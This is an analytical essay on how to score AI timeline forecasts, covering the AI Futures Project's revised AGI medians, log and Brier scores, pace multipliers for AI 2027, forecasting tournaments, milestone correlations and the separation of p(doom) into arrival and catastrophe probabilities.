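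A judge also can't run the test on dates alone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if the judge doesn't know how widely the possible values are spread, a rational person could be likely to produce any series of expected values, however much it jumps. Medians are even less useful to the judge, because a rational person's median can drift predictably.

### The AI Futures Project's medians

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, keeps a public record of revisions to its timeline forecasts. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the medians of two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, back to 2018 and 2021. Updates followed in April 2026 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*), August 2026 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) and November 2026 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

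The project's recent forecasts use three milestones. An automated coder (AC) is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. With a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and this is now the project's definition of AGI.

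| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Human-machine parity | about 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | HLMI | about 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | "Point of no return" | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | AGI (Kokotajlo), transformative AI (Lifland) | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | Transformative AI | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | AGI | 2027 | – |
| November 2023 | 99% of remote jobs automatable | 2027 | – |
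| January 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | AGI | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | AGI | 2027 | 2032 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | AC | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
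| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | December 2028 | – |
| August 2026 | TED-AI | November 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The project guessed the two earliest medians from the probabilities Kokotajlo had given for arrival by 2040, first 30 percent and then 40 percent. The TED-AI medians for April 2026 come from the project's statement that both had moved about a year and a half closer. Kokotajlo's August medians for SAR and TED-AI are from a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project site. The reader reasonably asked why he expected SAR a month after TED-AI, because an AI that matches top experts at virtually everything should be able to do AI research.

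Rows are comparable only if they use the same milestone. Comparing Kokotajlo's AC median from April 2026 with his SAR median from August would suggest a delay of about half a year, although his AC median had moved about eight months earlier. Newspapers made a similar mistake when they compared *AI 2027*'s modal year with the project's later medians. The AGI and TED-AI rows since January 2024 are close to a single series. In that series, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to the end of 2030 and then back to late 2028, while Lifland's moved from 2038 to 2031, out to 2035 and back to about 2033. The forecasts since August 2026 are also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down, so they aren't fully comparable with the earlier ones.

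The difference between two medians can understate how much the news changed a forecast. If Kokotajlo's hazard for an automated coder had been constant, the passage of time from April to August alone would have moved his median from mid-2028 to November 2028. He moved it to November 2027 instead, so the news made his median about a year earlier than it would have been.

Some changes of hazard came from rebuilding the model rather than from news about AI. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its forecasting model, its median for full coding automation moved three to five years later. *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the rebuild changed the project members' views more than new evidence had. Bayes' rule doesn't cover the discovery that one's model was badly built. Under the prequential principle, the new vintage replaces the old one whatever the reason for the revision.

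### What the vintages have cost so far

If the judge scores only the medians, none of these forecasts has received a penalty yet, because every median is later than December 2026. When a forecast gives only a year, the project uses the middle of that year, so Kokotajlo's forecasts of 2027 would receive the first penalties if AGI hasn't arrived by mid-2027.

The log score requires a whole curve, so the next table assumes a constant hazard for each median for AGI or TED-AI. It scores both men from the publication of *AI 2027* in April 2025 until 10 November 2026. Lifland's April 2026 median stays in force until the end of that period.

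| Penalty without AGI | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 vintage, frozen | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Successive vintages, live | 0.33 | 0.15 |

Kokotajlo's penalty so far is about twice Lifland's because he expected AGI sooner, and revising their forecasts has made little difference to either penalty. The assumption of a constant hazard probably overstates Kokotajlo's penalty. Under that assumption, his August median implies a 35 percent chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027, but the reader reported his actual figure as 23 percent. Under the same assumption, his April 2025 forecast will score better than Lifland's if AGI arrives before about August 2031.

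The August forecasts for an automated coder need less guesswork because each author gave a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile. Brendan Halstead, the third author, had a median of January 2029. The hazards below use the straight-line method.

| | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard up to the 10th percentile | 25% a year | 25% a year | 13% a year |
| Hazard from the 10th to the 50th | 71% a year | 29% a year | 23% a year |
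| Hazard from the 50th to the 90th | 67% a year | 8% a year | 4% a year |
| Penalty if 2027 ends without an AC | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Penalty if an AC arrives in mid-2027 | 0.78 | 1.46 | 1.59 |

If no company had an automated coder by 10 November, Kokotajlo and Halstead each received a penalty of 0.06 for the period when their August forecasts were in force. The penalties were the same even though their medians were 14 months apart, because their curves separate only in 2027.

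The November forecast gives a 35 to 65 percent chance of TED-AI before 2028, which implies an average hazard of 0.38 to 0.92 per year until then. Each month without TED-AI therefore adds 0.03 to 0.08 to its penalty, compared with less than 0.01 for Lifland's April 2025 forecast.

### Grading a story by its pace

*AI 2027* is a story that assigns no probabilities to its events. Lifland said on the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team wrote it because it knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) uses a pace multiplier, which is 1 if the world moves as fast as the story and 0.5 if it moves half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in October. In the story, valuations reached $500 billion in June, so the rise took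 six months instead of two, about a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Overall, the project estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65 percent of the story's pace.

The project converts a multiplier into a date by dividing the story's time intervals by it. In the story, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence fills 2027, beginning 21 months after publication and ending after 33. At 65 percent of the story's pace, it would begin after 32 months and end after 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the pace had risen to between 70 and 90 percent by August 2026. Kokotajlo used 75 percent, which implied an automated coder in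 mid-2027.

A pace multiplier doesn't measure how good a probability forecast was. Someone who was certain of the story and someone who gave it a 10 percent chance would both get 65 percent. A result of 65 percent also isn't necessarily bad. If AGI arrives in mid-2027 in the story, that is 27 months after publication. Kokotajlo's own median at the time was about 39 months away and Lifland's about 75, which correspond to 69 and 36 percent of the story's pace. Progress at 65 percent was therefore close to the pace Kokotajlo's median implied, and almost twice the pace Lifland's implied.

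The multiplier also depends on how the judge weights the predictions and which trajectory the judge compares with the outcome. Weighting each prediction equally, instead of each category, raises the multiplier to 75 percent, but it gives computing power almost half the weight, because 7 of the 15 predictions concern it. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of one trajectory from the project's 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on its published graph, which contained an error.

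Still, the pace multiplier uses evidence that the log score for AGI leaves out. Revenue, valuations and benchmarks provide new data every few months, while the log score reflects only that AGI hasn't arrived yet. The multiplier is therefore useful for writing the next vintage of a forecast, though not for grading the last one.

### An acceleration the model had almost ruled out

In November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. They admitted that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times in November 2026 below 4 percent.

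If the inference is right, that forecast gets a log score above 3.2 and a Brier score above 0.92. By Augenblick and Rabin's reasoning, a single jump from under 5 percent to certainty can reject a forecaster at the usual 95 percent level. But the model makes many forecasts, and the team reported this one because it had gone so wrong. Some 4 percent forecasts will come true in any large set, even if the forecasts are well calibrated.

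The outcome is also uncertain. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that METR estimated benchmark progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but that other assumptions about how hard the test questions were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The public version lacked most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, because Anthropic had removed it. If a judge thought it 70 percent likely that the speed-up had reached 1.7, a forecast of exactly 4 percent would have an expected log score of a little under 2.3.

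The project's reconstruction of *AI 2027* reaches a speed-up of 1.7 times around April 2027, so on this measure the world was five months ahead of the story. It had covered 24 months of the story in 19 months, a pace of 1.26. Yet in August, AI's contribution to research had been among the measures furthest behind. A pace multiplier can evidently change from slow to fast within one quarter. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts for SAR also remain widely spread, with their methods giving dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

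### Moving the goalposts

Forecasters should update when they get new evidence, even if a critic could complain that the project named 2027, moved to 2030 when progress was disappointing, and returned to 2027 when it picked up. But, as with "off on timing", the penalty for the earlier forecasts still stands. If 2027 ends without AGI, Kokotajlo's forecasts from December 2022 to January 2025 will have scored worse than Lifland's from the same period, whatever either man has published since.

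Moving the goalposts, strictly speaking, means changing what counts as success or hiding earlier expectations. Anyone can look up the project's old medians and where each was stated, so it has not hidden its expectations. It has, however, changed the milestone and the conditions several times, and although it explained these changes, they make its record harder to score.

A judge can go further with a fixed claim, such as AGI by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo gave this roughly 50 percent in January 2025, when 2027 was his median year. By the reader's account, his later figures were 25 percent and, in August 2026, 23 percent. In November he was between 35 and 65 percent. His total movement is between 0.08 and 0.24, while his uncertainty has fallen by only 0.02. He seems to have changed his mind without becoming surer, but one claim can't establish that. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using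 their main test unless total movement across all questions is at least 3, which would take a dozen or more claims like this one.

Lifland's early record suggests the opposite fault, updating too slowly. His median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031, though years passing without the event should by themselves have pushed it later. By 2024 an observer might have guessed the direction of his next revision, which is a sign of this fault. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, makes the same complaint about the reactions to METR's report, many of which look to him like people "fixing their failure to update previously". He still puts SAR in 2027 at a little under 50 percent.

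*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A forecaster who follows AI closely might therefore revise their forecast too much after each benchmark result and too little after several years of rapid progress.

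Forecasters could make both faults easier to check by giving probabilities for the same few dated claims in every version of their forecasts. Kokotajlo did this twice, giving 30 and then 40 percent for human-level AI by 2040, but his next forecast was for a "point of no return" by 2030.

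## How much evidence one event or many milestones can give

A difference between two log scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so it shows how strongly the outcome favors one forecaster over the other. Suppose C gives AGI a constant hazard of 1 percent a year and D gives it 5 percent. Each forecaster's penalty is −ln of the probability they gave to what happened, so

D's penalty − C's penalty = ln(C's probability / D's probability).

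By Bayes' rule, a reader should multiply their odds on C against D by the ratio in the brackets.

### Quiet years and early arrivals

After ten years without AGI, C has a penalty of 0.10 and D has 0.50. The likelihood ratio is exp(0.40), or about 1.5 to 1 in C's favor, so a reader who began undecided between them would be only 60 percent sure of C. The ratio reaches 20 to 1, enough to make the same reader 95 percent sure, after ln 20/0.04, or about 75, years without AGI. But even if C is right and the hazard is 1 percent a year, the chance of going that long without AGI is only 47 percent.

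An early arrival distinguishes C from D faster. Because D's hazard is five times C's, an arrival within the first few months favors D by almost 5 to 1. An arrival at year 10 favors D by 3.4 to 1, and one after year 40 favors C. No arrival date can favor D by more than 5 to 1, so the date alone can't make a reader who began undecided more than 83 percent sure of D.

The next table compares C with several bolder forecasters.

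| Rival's hazard | Ratio for C after 10 quiet years | Quiet years needed for 20 to 1 | Ratio for the rival if AGI comes at year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1.1 to 1 | 300 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 5% a year (D) | 1.5 to 1 | 75 | 4.8 to 1 |
| 10% a year | 2.5 to 1 | 33 | 9.1 to 1 |
| 50% a year | 134 to 1 | 6 | 31 to 1 |

Bold forecasts are easier to test, but the test is weak if they are bold only about a short period. In November the AI Futures Project gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. If 2027 ends without it, the outcome will favor even a forecaster who gave it no chance over the project by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 to 2.9.

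A forecaster's never-arrival share limits both the penalty for quiet years and the evidence those years can give against the forecaster. If D's share were 10 percent, quiet years could never favor anyone over D by more than 10 to 1.

Over ten years, C's expected lead in log score is 0.23 if C is right, and D's is 0.32 if D is right. A judge who wants a ratio of 20 to 1 needs a lead of 3.0, so watching for one event for a decade gives, on average, about a tenth of the evidence needed.

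### Thirty milestones and one pace of progress

Scoring many nearer events would give more evidence. Suppose that, as before, C assigns a hazard of 1 percent a year and D assigns 5 percent, but now to each of thirty milestones. C expects about three of them within ten years and D expects about twelve. If the milestones are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply and the differences in log score add up. After ten years, the correct forecaster leads by an average of 6.8 if that is C and 9.5 if it is D, which correspond to likelihood ratios of about 900 to 1 and 14,000 to 1.

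Many AI milestones depend on the same chips, money and training methods, so they are not independent. Suppose an optimist and a sceptic agree that AI progress will be either fast, with a hazard of 5 percent a year for every milestone, or slow, with a hazard of 1 percent. The optimist gives fast progress an 80 percent chance and the sceptic gives it 20 percent. Ten years later, twelve of the thirty milestones have happened.

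That result is about 18,000 times as likely if progress was fast, so the judge can be almost certain that it was. But the optimist had given fast progress only four times the probability that the sceptic had, so the result favors the optimist by 4 to 1, and even three hundred milestones couldn't raise that ratio. A judge who scored the milestones separately and added up the penalties would get about 140 to 1, because this method counts the same surprise repeatedly.

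Scoring live forecasts avoids the mistake if the outcomes become known one at a time and both forecasters revise after each. After one milestone happens, the sceptic should raise the probability of fast progress from 20 to 51 percent, and the optimist from 80 to 94 percent. Their probabilities for the next milestone should then be 25 and 38 percent, compared with 15 and 33 percent for the first. As their forecasts converge, each outcome does less to separate their scores, and the live penalties add up to the correct ratio of 4 to 1. Thirty frozen forecasts don't show how the forecasters would revise unless they also say how the milestones depend on one another.

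Most real cases lie between independence and a single shared pace. If the scores on each pair of milestones have correlation ρ, the average over n milestones is as reliable as an average over n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Thirty milestones are then equivalent to about 4.4 independent ones if ρ is 0.2, and about 1.9 if ρ is 0.5.

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for AI forecasts, but benchmark scores tend to rise together. Epoch AI notes that results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, correlate closely with results on coding and cybersecurity benchmarks. It suggests that all these benchmarks may reflect one underlying capability.

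Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions from a set that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. The forecasts showed no overall bias in either direction, but forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. A judge would therefore learn more from one benchmark, one revenue figure and one measure of computing power than from three benchmarks.

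### Why earthquake forecasters have it easier

Large earthquakes are also rare, but seismologists can test a forecast in many places at once. For the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) test, research groups divided California and its surroundings into 7,682 cells, each about ten kilometers across. They stated in advance how many earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more to expect in each cell from 2006 to 2010.

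The likelihood score for such a forecast closely resembles the censored log score, and a cell with no earthquakes counts like a year with no event. Each cell adds its expected number of earthquakes to the penalty, and each earthquake adds −ln of the number expected in its cell.

The test region had 31 such earthquakes in the five years. If two forecasts had expected the same total, but one had assigned twice the rate to every cell where an earthquake struck, the likelihood ratio would have been 2³¹, or about two billion to 1. This exaggerates the evidence, because earthquakes also come in clusters. A magnitude 7.2 earthquake in northern Mexico in April 2010 was linked to 16 of the other 30. Counting that cluster as one event leaves 15 events and lowers the ratio to about 33,000 to 1. That is still far more evidence than five years of watching for AGI could provide.

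Earthquake forecasts can be tested in each grid cell of California, but AGI forecasts can't be tested region by region, because a system built in one country would soon affect the others. Milestones are a poor substitute for cells because they test forecasts of other things. Results on a mathematics benchmark, for example, test a forecast of mathematics scores. They are evidence about an AGI forecast only if skill at forecasting those scores carries over to forecasting AGI.

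### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was partly meant to test whether it does. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of deliberation. The tournament rewarded them for their own accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025.

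Those answers covered four measures of AI progress. Three were scores on benchmarks of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the probability each group gave to what happened, with likelihood ratios added.

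| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 to 1 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 to 1 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 to 1 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. If all four just measured how fast language models improved, the evidence would be closer to that of a single typical outcome, or 2.8 to 1. The lower figure is probably more accurate, because three of the four involve mathematics or general exam questions, and the same models made progress on all of them.

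Over all 38 questions, neither the superforecasters nor the experts were clearly more accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts had also expected more progress in climate technology than the superforecasters, and there their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. One explanation for the experts' better results on AI is therefore that they expect rapid progress in whatever field they study, and AI happened to be the field that progressed rapidly.

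Individual participants did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat a simple formula that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, and predicting no change scores very well on such questions, as it would have on AGI so far, with the best possible score. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not outperform the trend formula either.

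The institute also checked whether accurate forecasters held different views about the long run than less accurate ones, including on the chance of human extinction by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither optimists nor pessimists can cite the tournament to show that good forecasters share their view of the risks.

Noisy scores could also produce a near-zero correlation. If only a quarter of the variation in people's accuracy came from skill and the rest from luck, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and long-run views would appear as 0.1. A sample of 169 people is too small to reliably distinguish that from zero. In an analysis by Metaculus, its community forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. In simulations, a perfectly calibrated forecaster giving the same probabilities would have scored worse than that nearly a quarter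 of the time, through luck alone. The simulations treated the questions as independent, so they probably understate the role of luck. The tournament, by comparison, had only 38 resolved questions, not all of them about AI.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who contributed to this research, had anticipated the difficulty in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), where they described the subject as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

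### Results since 2025

Few questions on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel have resolved so far, but several interim results suggest, as the tournament did, that forecasts of AI progress were too low. In late 2025 the median expert on the panel expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of the problems on a hard programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader replied that the test had only 15 problems, that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and that earlier models had together already solved three. The forecast was still much too low, but five problems are weak evidence that progress was five years ahead.

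In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes with 80 percent success. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

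People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. These forecasters were recruited mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half expected HLMI by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts for the measures with numerical answers.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
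| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

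The median forecasts for benchmarks were close, except mainly for Cybench, but revenue was almost double what the forecasters expected. They also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models, with medians of 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. Multiplying the medians gives that outcome a probability of 11.7 percent, slightly less than the 12.5 percent from three coin tosses.

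Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, AI researchers had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders said would happen in six months took six to eighteen. Superforecasters on the panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was also on the panel, forecast a FrontierMath score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, and the score was 94 percent by September.

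Todd's ranking is less reliable than the tournament's because he didn't apply a scoring rule to the groups and they answered different questions. His ranking seems to conflict with jessicata's finding that most of the predictions about 2025 she evaluated had overestimated progress. Both can be right, because she collected striking claims by individuals, many of them company leaders or enthusiasts, while most of Todd's evidence comes from the medians of large groups.

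### One proof and several failed forecasts

Almost everyone in Todd's comparison failed to foresee AI's progress in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) had reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. With a constant hazard, that implies 6 or 7 percent by September 2026. Todd had given 7 percent for a solution by December 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance of a solution that year.

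These three probabilities are similar but cover different lengths of time, so they imply different hazards. The panel's forecast implies about 6 percent a year, Todd's about 3 percent if he made it when he joined the panel in August 2025, and the forecast from the summer of 2026 about 10 percent. That last forecast implies the highest hazard and had been open for only months, so it should get the best log score of the three if the solution holds.

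All three forecasts concern the same event, so a judge shouldn't count them as three separate signs that forecasters underestimate AI. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field in which methods that work elsewhere seem to break down, and notes that forecasters have underestimated it every year. He adds that some experts see no problem. The shared pace of progress partly supports those experts, because even well-calibrated forecasters would miss many questions in the same direction during a fast period. It would not explain why forecasters kept missing in that direction after seeing the pace in each year's results.

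Forecasts can be well calibrated overall and still be biased about AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved forecasts and market contracts. Their probabilities generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### From milestones to the date of AGI

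A milestone can distinguish two AGI forecasts only if the forecasters disagreed about the milestone. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031 at the time, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how well benchmarks track progress toward AGI. If both expect a score of 80 percent on some benchmark, that result gives a likelihood ratio of 1, and thirty such results together still give a ratio of 1.

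The next table shows how this limits what a reader can learn. The reader gives each of three views a starting probability. The last column assumes many independent milestones, half of which arrive on time.

| View | Starting probability | Chance it gives each milestone | After one arrives | After many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI soon | 40% | 50% | 49% | 57% |
| AGI late, benchmarks rise slowly | 30% | 20% | 15% | 0% |
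| AGI late, benchmarks rise fast | 30% | 50% | 37% | 43% |

The milestones rule out the view that benchmarks will rise slowly, but most readers would then have to split that view's probability between "AGI soon" and views like Erdil's. In this example, no number of benchmark results could make the reader more than 57 percent sure that AGI is coming soon.

The 2025 survey fits this pattern. People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, so the results could in principle have shown which group forecast better. But the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

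Todd and Alexander think the record is a reason to expect more from AI than standard forecasts suggest. Someone who agrees could raise the near-term hazard in those forecasts, particularly for milestones like the ones that came early. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, thinks however that models have become impressive as quickly as people with short timelines expected, while their usefulness has grown only at the rate expected by people with long timelines. If he is right, benchmark results are weak evidence of when AI will replace human workers. Revenue is evidence against his view, since it grew faster than even the survey's optimistic respondents had forecast. But Todd concedes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as most forecasters correctly expected.

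Multiplying the speed of a long-range curve by the size of a recent miss would be a mistake. The panel's experts thought that 33 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro would take about five years, and it took perhaps a few weeks. Applying the same factor to their AGI forecast would move a date in 2050 to less than a year from now. Todd's rule for company leaders is milder and multiplies their timelines by one to three. It would turn Demis Hassabis's "two to three years" into two to nine, but Todd derived it from claims about the next few months, and nobody knows whether it holds for longer timelines.

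There is little evidence on how accuracy changes as forecasts reach further ahead. Prieto found that forecasts were not clearly less accurate on questions that took about two years to resolve than on those that resolved within a year. The tournament's resolved questions covered at most about three years. In the panel's spring 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 percent. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median expert put the chance at 25 percent by 2039 and 50 percent by 2050. Treated as one person's curve, these figures imply a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050, with an overall median around 2057. The average hazard until 2039 is about 1.6 percent a year. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, that will favor the panel over D, which has a hazard of 5 percent, by only 1.2 to 1.

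It is also unclear which group's curve to prefer. Superforecasters underestimated AI more than experts did in the 2022 tournament, but on the panel they now give earlier dates than the experts. Their median date for AGI, given that it arrives before 2100, is 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. They expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. Superforecasters may have learned from their earlier errors, so penalties for the 2022 forecasts may not show whose current forecasts are better.

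The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, eight years after the forecasts were made. One is the question about Nick Bostrom's opinion. If he has affirmed by then that AGI exists, the answer will favor the experts by 9 to 1; otherwise it will favor the superforecasters by 1.09 to 1.

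## Catastrophe forecasts and events that prevent scoring

A p(doom) combines two beliefs, that dangerous AI will arrive and that it will cause a catastrophe if it does. A judge can ask anyone with an undated p(doom) to separate the two, as David Krueger did. The forecaster then gives a hazard for the arrival of dangerous AI and a probability, q, that a catastrophe follows. If c is the probability that dangerous AI never arrives, the undated p(doom) is (1 − c)q.

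### What quiet years test

Suppose two people share D's hazard of 5 percent a year for the arrival of dangerous AI, but one puts q, the probability that it would cause a catastrophe, at 20 percent and the other at 1 percent. If ten years pass without dangerous AI, both will have given that outcome a 61 percent chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the ten years provide no evidence about q.

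A judge who drew a single catastrophe curve for each person would miss this. If the catastrophe came as soon as the AI did, the first person's chance of one within ten years would be 7.9 percent and the second's 0.4 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would seem to favor the second person by 1.08 to 1, although the AI they disagree about never existed. Years without a catastrophe are evidence about q only to the extent that dangerous AI may have arrived without anyone noticing.

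The main test of q begins when dangerous AI arrives. It requires a forecast of the delay between arrival and catastrophe, because a pessimist who gives none can always say that the catastrophe is still coming. Suppose both people think that a catastrophe, if one is coming, has an even chance of happening within three years of arrival. Ten years of survival after arrival would favor the second person by 1.2 to 1, and no length of survival could favor them by more than 0.99/0.80, or 1.24 to 1. The same ten years would favor the second person by 5.2 to 1 over someone who had said 90 percent.

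The 2022 tournament suggests that most of the disagreement about extinction from AI concerns q. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar reports a follow-up survey in which participants assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. On that assumption, the median superforecaster gave human extinction by 2100 a 1 percent chance and the median expert gave it 6 percent. Without the assumption, the same people's medians for extinction by AI were 0.225 and 2 percent. If each group were one person, and all the risk came from AGI arriving by 2070, these figures would imply that superforecasters gave AGI by then about a 23 percent chance and experts about 33 percent. The groups would then differ by a factor of 6 on the danger of AGI but only about 1.5 on its arrival. The calculation is rough because group medians don't combine the way one person's probabilities do, and because the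 follow-up question counted extinction from any cause.

### The tournament's extinction forecasts

In the tournament, the median AI expert gave extinction by AI a 3 percent chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. Extinction included a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, these probabilities imply hazards of −ln 0.97/78, or 0.04 percent a year, and −ln 0.9962/78, or 0.005 percent a year. Ten years without extinction would favor the lower forecast by exp(0.0034), or 1.003 to 1. A ratio of 20 to 1 would take about 8,800 such years.

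Neither group spread the risk evenly. Both also gave figures for 2030 and 2050, which the next table converts by the straight-line method. The last column shows how much survival to the end of each period would favor the superforecasters.

| Period | Experts' chance by the end | Experts' hazard per year | Superforecasters' chance by the end | Superforecasters' hazard per year | Ratio for the superforecasters |
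|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | 0.02% | 0.002% | 0.0001% | 0.00001% | 1.0002 to 1 |
| 2031 to 2050 | 1.1% | 0.054% | 0.03% | 0.0015% | 1.01 to 1 |
| 2051 to 2100 | 3% | 0.039% | 0.38% | 0.007% | 1.03 to 1 |

The experts assign very little of their forecast risk to the years before 2030, so the first years a judge can observe are the least informative. Even survival to 2100 would barely change the opinion of a reader who began undecided.

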